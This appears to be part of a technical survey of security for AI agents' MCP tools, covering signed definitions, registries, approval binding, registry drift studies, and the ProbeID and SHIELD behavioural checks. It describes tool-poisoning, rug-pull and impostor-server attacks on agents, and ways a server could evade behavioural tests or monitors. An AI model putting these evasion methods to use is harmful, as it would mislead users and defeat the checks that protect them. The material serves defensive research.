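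ETDI can also use OAuth, a common standard for granting software limited access. An identity provider, a service that verifies account holders' identities, issues a token that names the tool and its version. The host then trusts the identity provider instead of keeping a list of publishers' keys. The provider can revoke a publisher's credentials after a theft, but a host that checks tokens without contacting the provider may accept a stolen token until it expires.

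Bhatt and colleagues published demonstration code but did not measure how many attacks ETDI stops or how much delay it adds. ETDI might also miss their main example of a rug pull, in which a wallpaper tool keeps its name and version while its server's code changes to search the user's documents. To detect changes behind a tool, ETDI can include a digest of the server's API specification, but in this example the API, and therefore the digest, could stay the same.

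### Registries that approve each tool

Narajala, Huang and Habler (2025), in *Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting*, give the job of vouching to a company's administrators. Only an administrator can add a tool or an agent to the registry, and each gets a unique identifier. An agent that wants to use a tool goes through these steps:

1. It proves its identity to the registry and searches for a tool. The results include only tools that the company's policies might let it use.
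2. It asks for permission to use one tool for a particular purpose.
3. The registry checks the agent's entry, the tool's entry and the policies.
4. If the request passes, the registry issues a short-lived credential for that tool.
5. The agent uses the credential to call the tool, and the registry logs the request.

Server B could enter such a registry as the company's mail service only if an administrator made a mistake. If an administrator deactivates a tool, its listing and credentials stop working immediately. The registry can also sign the information it returns, including A2A Agent Cards. This shows that the registry supplied the card, but the signature would help with Kumar's two `payments` agents only if the registry had checked who owned each one.

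The registry also gives each tool a trust score based on its version, known vulnerabilities and maintenance history. The score helps in choosing between genuine tools, but it doesn't detect impostors, because a carefully maintained imitation could score higher than a neglected original.

Narajala and colleagues describe two attacks in detail. In one, a rogue administrator registers a malicious code scanner and changes the access policy so that agents will use it. Yet they also assume that the administrator can be trusted. They suggest that two people review each registration, which would help, provided that neither can add an entry alone. They outline how to build the system with common software but leave testing against simulated attacks to future work.

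A registry's approval is more useful if it stays with the tool after installation. In *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026), the publisher signs a package when preparing it, and the registry adds its own signature on publication. The installer can then check both who made the package and which registry supplied it. The registry's signature addresses dependency confusion.

Mas and colleagues published a blueprint for a trustworthy MCP registry in *Future Internet* in 2026, covering cryptographic provenance and integrity while tools run. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups the blueprint with ETDI and the administrator's registry as defences that act when a host or registry admits a tool.

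### Signing the server and listing its tools

A host can also check a server as a whole and then decide separately which of its tools to allow. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, describes a system of this kind already used in Enclawed, agent software made by Metere's company. The server publishes a small signed document at a fixed web address that gives its identity, publisher, version, and clearance (the most sensitive level of data the server may handle).

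Before the host uses the server, it refuses the connection unless all of these are true:

1. The document is readable and says it is for an MCP server.
2. It has a signature and identifies the key that made it.
3. The key is on the host's own list of trusted signers and has not expired.
4. The host allows that signer to vouch for the clearance in the document.
5. The signature is valid.
6. The clearance is at least as high as the task requires.
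7. If the document lists web hosts, the server is at one of them.

Each clearance has a rank, so the sixth check compares two numbers:

```
accept if  rank(server's clearance) ≥ rank(required clearance)
```

In the default scheme, "internal" has rank 1 and "confidential" has rank 2. If the report for Dana is confidential and server B has only an internal clearance, the host refuses because 1 is less than 2. Changing the clearance in server B's document would invalidate the signature that covers it. A low-level signer can't give server B a higher clearance either, because the fourth check limits what each signer can approve.

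The host also has a list of permitted tool names for each server. In the original use, an agent could search Gmail and write drafts through Google's MCP server but could not call a tool that deleted everything. The host compares names exactly, so it also rejects look-alike names. If the server adds a tool, the agent can't call it until the operator puts it on the list.

Metere had a language model generate 27,025 distinct tool names meant to slip past the list and 14,378 forged documents, and the host rejected them all. These large numbers add little evidence, because an exact comparison rejects every name that isn't on the list and the model had no private key to sign with. The hand-built tests were more informative. They showed that an earlier version accepted a genuine document copied from one server to another, which led to the seventh check. Such a copy still passes if the signer left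 out the optional list of hosts.

Google doesn't publish a signed document for its Gmail server, so Enclawed relies on a signed file in its own software that names the server and its permitted tools. The live test with Gmail shows that the tool list works with a real service, but it did not cover the signed document. For the rest of the system to work between companies, other publishers have to adopt the format.

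The proposed standard is also inconsistent about unrecognised fields. Its text requires hosts to ignore them, but its formal schema rejects any document that contains one, so one host could accept a document that another rejects.

The signature covers the server but not its tool definitions, so a permitted tool can change its description without failing a check. The list of permitted tools controls which tools the host will run, but the host still sends the model the server's full list. A tool that the host would never run could therefore shadow a permitted one, as Invariant Labs' adding tool did. To prevent this, the host should also keep the definitions of forbidden tools out of the prompt.

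The system also lacks revocation, so there is no way yet to announce that someone has stolen a signer's key. The key can have an expiry date, but if that date is a year away, a thief could use the key for the whole year unless every operator removes it by hand.

### Credentials that belong to one agent

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a permanent identifier and a card with separate signatures for its developer, its code, the organisation that operates it and the setting in which it runs. Someone who takes over the operator's system still can't sign as a different developer or substitute other code.

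When an agent advertises a tool, it must present a credential from the tool's provider. The credential includes the agent's identifier, so another agent can't copy and reuse it. Before working with the agent, another party checks who issued the credential, whether it belongs to this agent, whether it is still fresh, and whether it stays within the agent's permissions.

This prevents an agent from claiming a tool it has no right to use. It doesn't by itself show whether the provider is the company the user had in mind, so someone still has to establish which issuers to trust. Zou and colleagues call their work a positioning paper and leave performance tests and detailed proofs to later publications.

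*TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) stores digests and ownership records on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, and keeps longer descriptions on ordinary servers. Anyone can check a description against its digest, but a permanent record that someone registered a name first doesn't prove they had a right to it.

In the *NANDA Adaptive Resolver*, agents have hierarchical names such as `nanda.mit.edu:lab15:robot42`. The organisation that controls `nanda.mit.edu` decides who manages `lab15`, and that manager decides who gets `robot42`. The resolver can return different addresses to different callers, for instance to choose a nearby data centre (Zinky, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025). A host that pinned the agent's address would therefore raise false alarms, so it should pin the agent's key instead.

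| Design | What it ties together | How it withdraws trust | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Administrator's registry | A tool's entry and an administrator's approval | An administrator deactivates the entry | Design with an outline for building it |
| ETDI | A publisher's key and a tool's definition, version and permissions | The identity provider revokes credentials | Demonstration code, no measurements |
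| Attested admission | A signer's key and a server's identity and clearance | The key expires, or operators remove it | In use, tested by its developer |
| InterSAGE | A provider's credential and one agent's identifier | The other party rejects credentials that are no longer fresh | Conceptual design |
| TessIndex | A tool's permanent identifier, owner and digest | The registry revokes the entry | Proposed architecture |
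| NANDA resolver | A hierarchical name and an address suited to the caller | Stored referrals expire | Proposed architecture |

ETDI most directly addresses the changed word in the `send_email` description, because its signature covers that text. Attested admission is more mature but would not detect the change. A host could use both, with attested admission checking the server and ETDI checking each tool definition.

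### What registries and hosts check today

In the official MCP registry, publishers prove they own a name by showing that they control a GitHub account or an internet domain. NHIMG's *MCP registry architecture raises new identity and trust questions* calls this link between publisher and name the real basis of trust in a system of connected registries. The ownership check would stop server B from publishing under the company's domain, but it doesn't verify that the company's tools are safe.

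A registry also needs to repeat such a check, because ownership of a name can change. Someone who registers the name of a deleted GitHub account can prove that they control it, just as the original developer could. Domains can also expire and change owners. A registry can reduce the risk by recording the account's permanent numeric identifier, which a new owner of the name won't share, or by requiring each update to be signed with the original key.

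Stacklok's ToolHive checks the code of servers in its built-in registry. It computes the digest of the server's container image, a package with the program and everything it needs to run. According to Stacklok's *From unknown to verified*, ToolHive then looks for signatures on that image and checks that it came from the expected source code and build process. This is stronger than signing the tool definition, because a change to the program changes the image's digest. It works only when the user runs the server locally, since the user doesn't have a remote server's image.

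Products are also starting to compare tools with saved definitions. In Microsoft's specification *MCP Security Gateway*, a gateway compares each tool's schema with a stored baseline and rates how serious any change is. Microsoft has also planned a registry of MCP servers for Windows. According to Stanley's *MCP security isn’t inevitable*, the registry would require each server to have signed code, a package identity and a declaration of the privileges it needs.

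There is still no agreed format for signing an MCP tool definition. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), a draft standard, would add signatures that cover the whole definition. Sharif revised the draft in August 2026, but it is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards and lets anyone submit a draft.

Model Context Protocol has a Security Interest Group whose charter, which Chen and colleagues date to 13 June 2026, covers most of these questions. They include how a server should prove its identity, whom hosts should trust to sign such proofs and how hosts can verify the packages they run. The group will also consider whether a change to an approved tool should count as a new version, a reason to ask the user again or a security incident. It passes proposals to other groups and does not run the registry, so its charter lists problems to work on but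 gives hosts no new rules yet.

### Tying an approval to one call

All these checks concern the tool or its server, but a user who approves an email to Dana is also approving a particular address and text. If anything changes after the user clicks "yes", the approval should no longer count.

A host can enforce this by computing a digest of the whole call when it shows the confirmation box:

```
approval = SHA-256( server's identifier, definition's digest,
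                    arguments, expiry time, one-time number )
```

Just before sending the call, the host recomputes the digest from its contents. If someone has replaced Dana's address, the digests differ and the host stops. The server's identifier would have exposed Cursor's old routing fault. The one-time number prevents a single approval from sending the same email twice. If a gateway or the server makes the final check, the host must sign the approval so that other software can't forge it.

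Several of the proposals contain parts of this. In ETDI, the host can check each call with a policy engine, giving it the tool's identity, the action, the target (such as a recipient's address) and the circumstances. The engine applies rules written in advance, and ETDI's sample code doesn't attach the result to the call that follows. The administrator's registry issues a credential limited to one tool and operation, and potentially to particular data. If the credential isn't limited to particular data, an agent could use it to send a different report.

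In Sharif's draft, the host signs each message and adds a one-time number and a timestamp, so the recipient can detect an altered or repeated call. This protects the message after it is signed, but if a misleading description has already led the model to use the wrong address, the host will sign the message with that address in it.

Binding the approval to the call's arguments would not have prevented this either, but it would guarantee that the address on the screen was the one in the call. The user also has to be able to see that address. In Invariant Labs' test, Cursor's confirmation box hid much of the input, and a digest of arguments that nobody has read shows only that someone clicked. For agents that make hundreds of calls, users will need to approve a range, such as any recipient at the company's own domain, and the host can then check that each call falls within it.

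### Lost keys, gatekeepers and honest updates

In 5,659 setup examples on mcp.so, Li and Gao found nine GitHub tokens that developers had published by accident, five of which still worked in July 2025. Some of these developers would presumably mishandle a signing key too. Storing the key offline, as Metere's scheme assumes, limits the damage, because a thief with only the GitHub token could change a definition but not sign it. However, it also gives publishers more work for each release.

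Publishers also lose keys and replace them for ordinary reasons. A host can accept a new key if the old one signed it, but that doesn't help a publisher who has lost the old one. Someone must then confirm the publisher's identity another way, and an attacker can try to deceive that person. Signing through an identity provider is practical for small publishers because an account is easier to recover than a key, but an attacker who takes over the account can sign as the publisher.

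Whoever runs a central registry can delay a competitor, make a mistake that affects every user or become a target for attackers. Narajala and colleagues acknowledge that their registry could be a bottleneck and a single point of failure. These risks seem acceptable inside a company, which already decides what software its employees may install. For the public, it would be better to standardise the signature format and let each host choose its signers. Metere takes this approach, and argues that only MCP's maintainers can get everyone to use one format. Most users will still accept their host's default signers, so host developers would become gatekeepers.

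Legitimate updates are likely to be the most frequent nuisance. If a user has 100 tools and each publisher edits its definition twice a year, strict pinning would produce 200 approval requests a year, or about four a week, nearly all for harmless changes. People who see that many requests will probably stop reading them and approve a harmful change as quickly as the others.

Hosts can reduce the number by grouping changes from one server and showing only the words that differ. A company can have one specialist approve an update for everyone. Rating changes by seriousness, as in Microsoft's specification, also helps, but a rule based on the schema alone would miss the change from "one" to "every". Changes to descriptions therefore need review even when they look like copy-editing.

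Even with better key management, harmful tools can have valid signatures. The impostor behind `postmark-mcp` could have signed all sixteen versions with the same key, and version 1.0.16 would have passed as a genuine update. Checking at the first installation that the key belonged to Postmark would have stopped that attack, but it would not protect against a real company that turned malicious or lost control of its servers.

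Signatures still help in such cases because they show which key approved the harmful version, and a registry can then withdraw everything else signed with that key. Limits on what each tool may do can reduce the damage in the meantime. But if an operator changes only the code on a remote server, the definition and its digest stay the same, so the host's checks still pass.

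## Tools that change behind an unchanged name, and checks on their behaviour

The last binding of a tool call, from the registered tool to the code that runs, can change while the tool's name and definition stay the same. If that code runs on a remote server, the host can't see it.

A tool's behaviour can also change while its version number stays the same. The publisher assigns that number to its own package, but the tool's answers also depend on the libraries the package loads, the data it reads and any online services it calls. If server A passes its messages to a separate delivery company, that company can change how it handles attachments while server A stays at version 1.0.0.

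### Rug pulls and honest drift

Drift is any change over time in a tool's definition or behaviour. A rug pull is a deliberate change that turns a tool against its users after they have approved it. The rug pull in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp attack changed a tool's description, while the one in `postmark-mcp` changed the code. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) also cites MCPoison, a 2025 flaw in which agents in code editors kept trusting an approved tool configuration after someone had changed what it ran.

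A rug pull can look just like maintenance from the outside. For example, a server that moves to a new web address may have a new hosting company or a new owner. Honest updates are also very common, so a host that treated every change as an attack would almost always be wrong. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents cope with updates, draws on 515 servers with 9,273 past versions, an average of 18 per server.

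### How often registry listings change

In August 2026, the official MCP registry listed 21,643 servers, 8,900 of which had published more than one version. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared each version of those 8,900 servers with the next. At some point, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or web address, and 370 (4.2%) had moved to a different web host under the same registry name. MCP doesn't notify applications that already use a server when it moves. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but the registry can't distinguish a migration from a takeover.

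Kraishan also reports that 40.6% of the 8,900 servers changed "silently". This is less alarming than it sounds, because the category includes every rewritten description, even one that only corrects a spelling mistake, and 36.4% of the servers had a rewritten description. Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan concludes that a typical review at installation was out of date the same day. But publishers may have been correcting new listings within hours, in which case most users would have installed the corrected version.

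Bharti's *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) compared 120 snapshots of one registry over 89 days, from April to July 2026. Among servers with enough observations, 75.2% never changed their listing. About 11.9% of listings changed within 30 days, and only 3.3% changed their description in that time.

These results are closer to Kraishan's than they look. The 51.1% leaves out the 12,743 servers that had published only one version. If they are included, 21% of all servers had changed, compared with about 25% in Bharti's data. The match is only rough because the periods and the fields compared differ.

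Bharti also shows why a daily rate is a poor guide to how long a review stays current. On a typical day, 1.465% of listings changed. If each change affected a different server, the share that had changed after 30 days would be:

```
1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ ≈ 0.36
```

The measured share was a third of that, because the same servers changed repeatedly. The most active 5% produced 61% of all changes.

Concentrating review on the servers that change most works badly for catching changes to descriptions. When Bharti used past changes to pick 5% of servers for review, the selection included only about 20% of the existing servers that later changed their descriptions. Few servers had changed their descriptions before, and about half of those that later did so had not yet joined the registry when Bharti made the selection. Bharti recommends reviewing a description whenever its digest changes and regularly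 checking the whole registry to cover new servers.

Neither study observed what the tools do. None of the 72,606 version records that Kraishan collected contains a tool definition, because the registry doesn't store them. The descriptions in Bharti's data summarise whole servers in at most 100 characters, and aren't the tool descriptions that a model reads. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) points out that Bharti's data also end on the day the July 2026 version of MCP came out, so they miss any changes that publishers made in response.

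### Calling the same tools for eleven weeks

Researchers have to call tools repeatedly to measure their behaviour, but many servers don't stay online long enough. In *Exposed by Design* (2026), 193 of 464 internet-facing servers were unreachable about three days after the researchers first confirmed them.

Chen and colleagues checked tool behaviour on 16 public servers, which they ran themselves at exact, fixed versions. They first called 59 read-only tools three times each with the same inputs to measure how much the answers varied on their own. They then repeated the calls eleven times over the next eleven weeks. After excluding three cases caused by their own test setup, they found seven tools whose answers changed by more than the initial variation.

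| Tools that changed | What changed | Likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three weather tools | Forecasts and readings | New weather data |
| One tool that recommends Amazon cloud documentation | The recommendations, until none matched the original responses | The online service behind it |
| Two file tools and one demonstration tool | The wording of error messages | A newer library, loaded when the researchers reinstalled the servers |

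Chen and colleagues found no evidence of malice in any of these changes. The weather tools were working as intended, and the error messages changed only in form. The recommender is the most interesting case because its answers moved steadily away from the original ones while its version number and two other tools on its server stayed the same.

Pinning a server's version can fail even when the software runs locally, as the reinstalled servers show. Their publishers had allowed a range of versions for one library that spanned two major releases, so reinstalling the same server version loaded a different library version. Pinning every library's version, or checking the digest of a complete container image as ToolHive does, would prevent this. Neither would have kept the recommender's answers the same, because they came from an outside service.

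Seven of 59 is 12%, but this is not an estimate for MCP tools in general, because Chen and colleagues chose servers that came from reputable publishers and needed no access key. Ten of the tools that gave consistent answers returned only errors, so their consistency is weak evidence of how they behave with valid input.

### Why copied descriptions leave the choice to chance

When an impostor copies a tool's name, description and schema, behaviour may be the only difference left. Suppose a list has one genuine tool and k imitators with identical definitions, in random order. A model or retriever that sees only the definitions has no reason to prefer any of them, so its chance of choosing the genuine one is:

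```
P(correct) = 1 / (k + 1)
```

When a model can't distinguish a tool from its imitators, its chance of choosing the right one is 50% with one imitator and 11.1% with eight, however good the model is. A trusted key or identifier can identify the right tool, but the host has to check the tool's responses to detect whether the code behind it has changed.

### How ProbeID compares behaviour

ProbeID, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, compares a tool's responses with ones the host saved when it first approved the tool:

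1. At approval, the host generates test inputs that fit the tool's schema, including extreme values, and saves the tool's responses. The experiments used up to 512 inputs per tool.
2. Before it relies on the tool later, the host secretly draws m of these inputs at random and sends them to every candidate.
3. It removes fields that normally vary, such as timestamps and request numbers, sorts the remaining fields and rounds long decimals.
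4. It measures how far each candidate's responses are from the saved ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, and takes the average.
5. It picks the candidate with the smallest average distance.
6. It abstains if even that candidate is too far from the saved responses, or if the next candidate is almost as close.

For example, suppose server A also has a `find_contact` tool. These are its saved response for Dana and a candidate's response to the same input:

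```
saved      name: Dana   email: dana@example.com   office: Leeds   updated_at: 1 August
candidate  name: Dana   email: dana@example.net   office: Leeds   updated_at: 1 October
```

The host ignores `updated_at`, and one of the other three fields differs, so the distance is 1/3. Exact comparison, a simpler method, would count the whole response as different and give a distance of 1. Comparing field by field makes the result less sensitive to random variation, but it also makes a small, harmful change harder to detect. If the response had 40 fields, the wrong email address would add only 1/40 to the distance.

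ProbeID also compares whether each call succeeded and any change it can observe in the server's stored data. If only one server is registered under the trusted name, the host has no second candidate to compare and checks only whether the distance is small enough. This happens in an ordinary rug pull, because the altered tool has replaced the original.

### How many test inputs are enough

Chen and colleagues prove a bound for the case in which the genuine tool is among the candidates. The nearest candidate behaves like the genuine tool with probability at least 1 − δ if:

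```
m > (2 / γ²) · ln( 2(n + k) / δ )
```

- m is the number of test inputs, which are the same for every candidate.
- n is the number of tools before any imitators appear, and k is the number of imitators, so there are at most n + k candidates.
- γ is the margin. On average, every wrong candidate is at least γ further from the saved responses than the genuine tool is.
- δ is the chance of a wrong choice that the host is willing to accept.
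- ln is the natural logarithm.

In the proof, each measured distance is an average over random inputs and may differ from the true average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded values, shows that one candidate's measurement is off by γ/2 or more with probability at most 2e^(−mγ²/2). If all n + k measurements are off by less than γ/2, the genuine tool stays nearest. The probability that at least one is off by more than that is at most 2(n + k)e^(−mγ²/2). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives the bound.

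With nine candidates, a margin of 0.5 and a 5% chance of error:

```
m > (2 / 0.25) · ln( 18 / 0.05 ) = 8 × 5.886 = 47.1,  so m = 48
```

| Candidates | Margin γ | Test inputs | Calls to all candidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 0.5 | 48 | 432 |
| 90 | 0.5 | 66 | 5,940 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 1,178 | 10,602 |

Ten times as many candidates require only 18 more inputs, because the number of inputs grows logarithmically with the number of candidates. The host still has to send every input to every candidate, so the number of calls rises almost fourteenfold. The margin γ has a much larger effect on the number of inputs, which is proportional to 1/γ². An imitator that differs only slightly from the genuine tool therefore takes many inputs to detect.

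A host can't look up γ in advance, because it depends on what the imitator does. The host can choose a margin it wants to detect, but the guarantee won't cover smaller differences. The proof also assumes that the host draws its inputs at random and that the response to one test doesn't affect the next.

The bound applies when ProbeID must choose a tool. If ProbeID may abstain, guaranteeing that it will choose the genuine tool takes four times as many inputs, or 189 in the first example, and requires that no other candidate behave identically. The 5% limit then applies to the chance that ProbeID makes a choice and gets it wrong, so if it made a choice in only 10% of cases, up to half of those choices could be wrong.

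### Results on saved responses

Chen and colleagues first tested ProbeID on saved responses from real web services. They gave each genuine tool up to 64 imitators with the same description. The imitators either altered every value in a response or dropped a field. With eight imitators, ProbeID chose the genuine tool in 95.6% of cases. Two retrievers and a language model that saw only the definitions were right 11.1% of the time, the same as chance.

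In a separate experiment with four imitators, they compared several ways of measuring the difference between responses. They also added noise by inserting varying fields that the host didn't know to ignore, or by randomly changing a fifth of the values. These are the percentages of correct choices:

| What the host compares | No noise | Unexpected varying fields | A fifth of values changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
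| Responses, with partial credit (ProbeID's main method) | 95.2 | 95.0 | 92.7 |
| Responses, exact match only | 95.2 | 8.3 | 64.1 |
| Whole sets of responses, with a statistical test | 95.2 | 95.1 | 94.9 |
| Only the type and length of each response | 92.7 | 85.1 | 90.5 |
| Digests of the tool definitions | 20.2 | 20.2 | 20.2 |

Without noise, exact comparison did as well as the more elaborate methods. Comparing only type and length did nearly as well, which suggests that these imitators were easy to catch. The digests did no better than chance because the definitions were identical. Telling the tools apart therefore required calling them, and the best way to compare their responses depends on how noisy the responses are.

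The 95.6% also comes from forcing ProbeID to choose after at most 12 tests. When Chen and colleagues applied limits based on their theory to the same cases, ProbeID chose a tool in only 69 of 450 cases with eight imitators, all correctly, and abstained in the rest. In those cases, a host that needs an answer would have to run more tests or ask the user.

Removing varying fields caused some of the errors in the comparison experiment. When the researchers left those fields in and added no noise, the score rose from 95.2% to 97.4%, because some imitators had altered only a date or an identifier. The date may matter most for a tool that looks up invoices, so the list of ignored fields should depend on the tool.

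### Wrong answers in completed tasks

Chen and colleagues then gave an agent 16 tasks that used servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. They replaced the genuine servers with altered ones under the same names. They found the wrong values by repeating the agent's calls on the genuine servers and comparing the responses. They counted a task as corrupted if the agent received at least one wrong value.

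| Check before using a tool | Wrong responses | Corrupted tasks | Calls refused | Test calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93 | 15 of 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial credit, up to 512 inputs | 20 | 9 of 16 | 102 | 126,428 |
| Exact match, up to 32 inputs | 22 | 8 of 16 | 84 | 8,412 |

The task success score was 1.000 with both genuine and altered servers, whether or not ProbeID's main check was used. The language model that judged the work didn't rate the corrupted runs lower either, so a user could get a wrong body-mass calculation from an agent with a perfect score. The judge was the same model as the agent, and a different one might have noticed more, but any judge would find it hard to spot a plausible wrong number without the right one for comparison.

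Three runs of the main comparison each gave counts of 15 and 9 corrupted tasks. ProbeID never refused a genuine server in this trial. Exact comparison gave about the same protection with a fifteenth of the test calls, because these tools nearly always gave the same answer to the same input. Chen and colleagues chose this setting with fewer calls after seeing earlier results, so it needs a test on new servers.

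### What behavioural tests miss

All 20 wrong responses that remained under the main check came from two tools whose test responses matched the saved ones perfectly. One converts batches of measurements, and its complicated schema led the generator to produce only seven different inputs. None of those inputs used a type of conversion that the altered server got wrong, so drawing more from the same seven could not have revealed the change.

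The other tool calculates the determinant of a matrix that the agent stored earlier under a name. The test inputs used invented names, so both servers correctly replied that no such matrix existed. A useful test would need to store a matrix first. Stateful tools, which keep data from earlier calls, often need this kind of preparation.

Stateful tools can also make a genuine server look false. Chen and colleagues tested a counter that adds one on every call, so repeating an earlier input gives a different total. ProbeID abstained every time, even though the genuine counter was present. When each test series started on a fresh copy of the server, ProbeID identified the right counter every time. A company can start fresh copies of its own software, but it can't usually reset another company's remote server.

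An attacker can exploit gaps in the tests. If an altered tool answers correctly on a share ρ of inputs, it passes m random tests with probability ρᵐ. With ρ = 0.9, this probability is 18.5% for 16 tests and 0.6% for 48. These figures apply only if the attacker doesn't know the test inputs. In the agent trial, the main check usually sent a tool's whole set of inputs each time, so a server could have recorded them during one check and answered them correctly from then on. A server that can recognise test calls could also behave well during them and still misbehave in real use.

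Chen and colleagues also told a language model how ProbeID works and had it write imitators. With eight of these, ProbeID identified the genuine tool in 10% of cases and abstained in the rest. It couldn't have chosen an imitator, because the genuine tool was present and matched its saved responses exactly. But an attacker may still be able to stop the agent from using the genuine tool by making ProbeID abstain.

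A more basic limit is that ProbeID can't detect side effects that don't appear in a tool's response. If version 1.0.16 of `postmark-mcp` returned the usual confirmation after sending its blind copy, ProbeID would have found no difference. The host also can't test `send_email` hundreds of times without sending hundreds of emails, unless the publisher provides a test mode. A dishonest publisher could leave the blind copy out of that mode.

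The saved responses also have to come from a benign tool. If the tool was already malicious when the host approved it, ProbeID will treat the malicious behaviour as correct and may reject the repaired version.

### The cost of testing and of legitimate updates

Recording the saved responses for the agent trial took 76,174 calls across four servers. In a later study, a full check took about 0.66 seconds for a local tool but about 4.2 minutes for a slow weather service. Paid services may charge for each call. Testing in stages reduces the number of calls because the host can stop once the answer is clear. For local tools that gave wrong values on every input, this cut the average from 512 test calls to 8.

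The later study covered 38 tools, and Chen and colleagues fixed its main rules before they drew the test inputs. Small changes were the hardest to catch. For 14 of 22 local tools, an altered version that gave wrong answers on about one input in twenty passed the full check. For the noisiest weather tool, the allowance for normal variation was so loose that a replacement with every answer changed also passed.

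A stricter rule, added after these results, caught all of these replacements. But with partial credit it also rejected every legitimate update that changed an answer, including updates that only added a field or reworded an error message. The test detects a difference from the saved responses, but someone still has to decide whether the new behaviour is acceptable. If it is, the host has to record new responses.

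### Monitoring live responses

A host can avoid test calls by monitoring the responses that the agent receives in normal use. Rostamzadeh and colleagues built a monitor called SHIELD, which uses the first calls of a session to learn which fields a tool returns, how many records to expect and what range the numbers fall in. It blocks later responses that differ too much from this pattern. SHIELD needs no responses saved at approval, but it needs the server to behave honestly at the start of the session.

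The test of SHIELD used 360 tasks in which a server answered honestly at first and then began to return false, incomplete or malicious responses. Across six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the attacks succeeded 69.5% of the time without SHIELD and 42.7% with it. SHIELD also wrongly flagged 7.7% of honest responses.

The 42.7% includes attacks that SHIELD detected but couldn't repair. When a server stopped returning data, SHIELD could block the empty response, but the agent still couldn't finish the task. Responses with real data about the wrong thing, such as another company's share price, are more worrying. These attacks succeeded 90.6% of the time without SHIELD and 74.0% with it, because the data had the usual fields and plausible values. ProbeID could catch such a switch if one of its test inputs triggered it, since the host would have stored the correct answer.

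Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue that the honest phase makes agents less suspicious, but they leave to later work how the timing of the switch affects the attack. The high success rate may simply mean that agents accept whatever a tool returns. In that case, a server could return false results from its first response and succeed just as often, and SHIELD would have no honest pattern to learn from.
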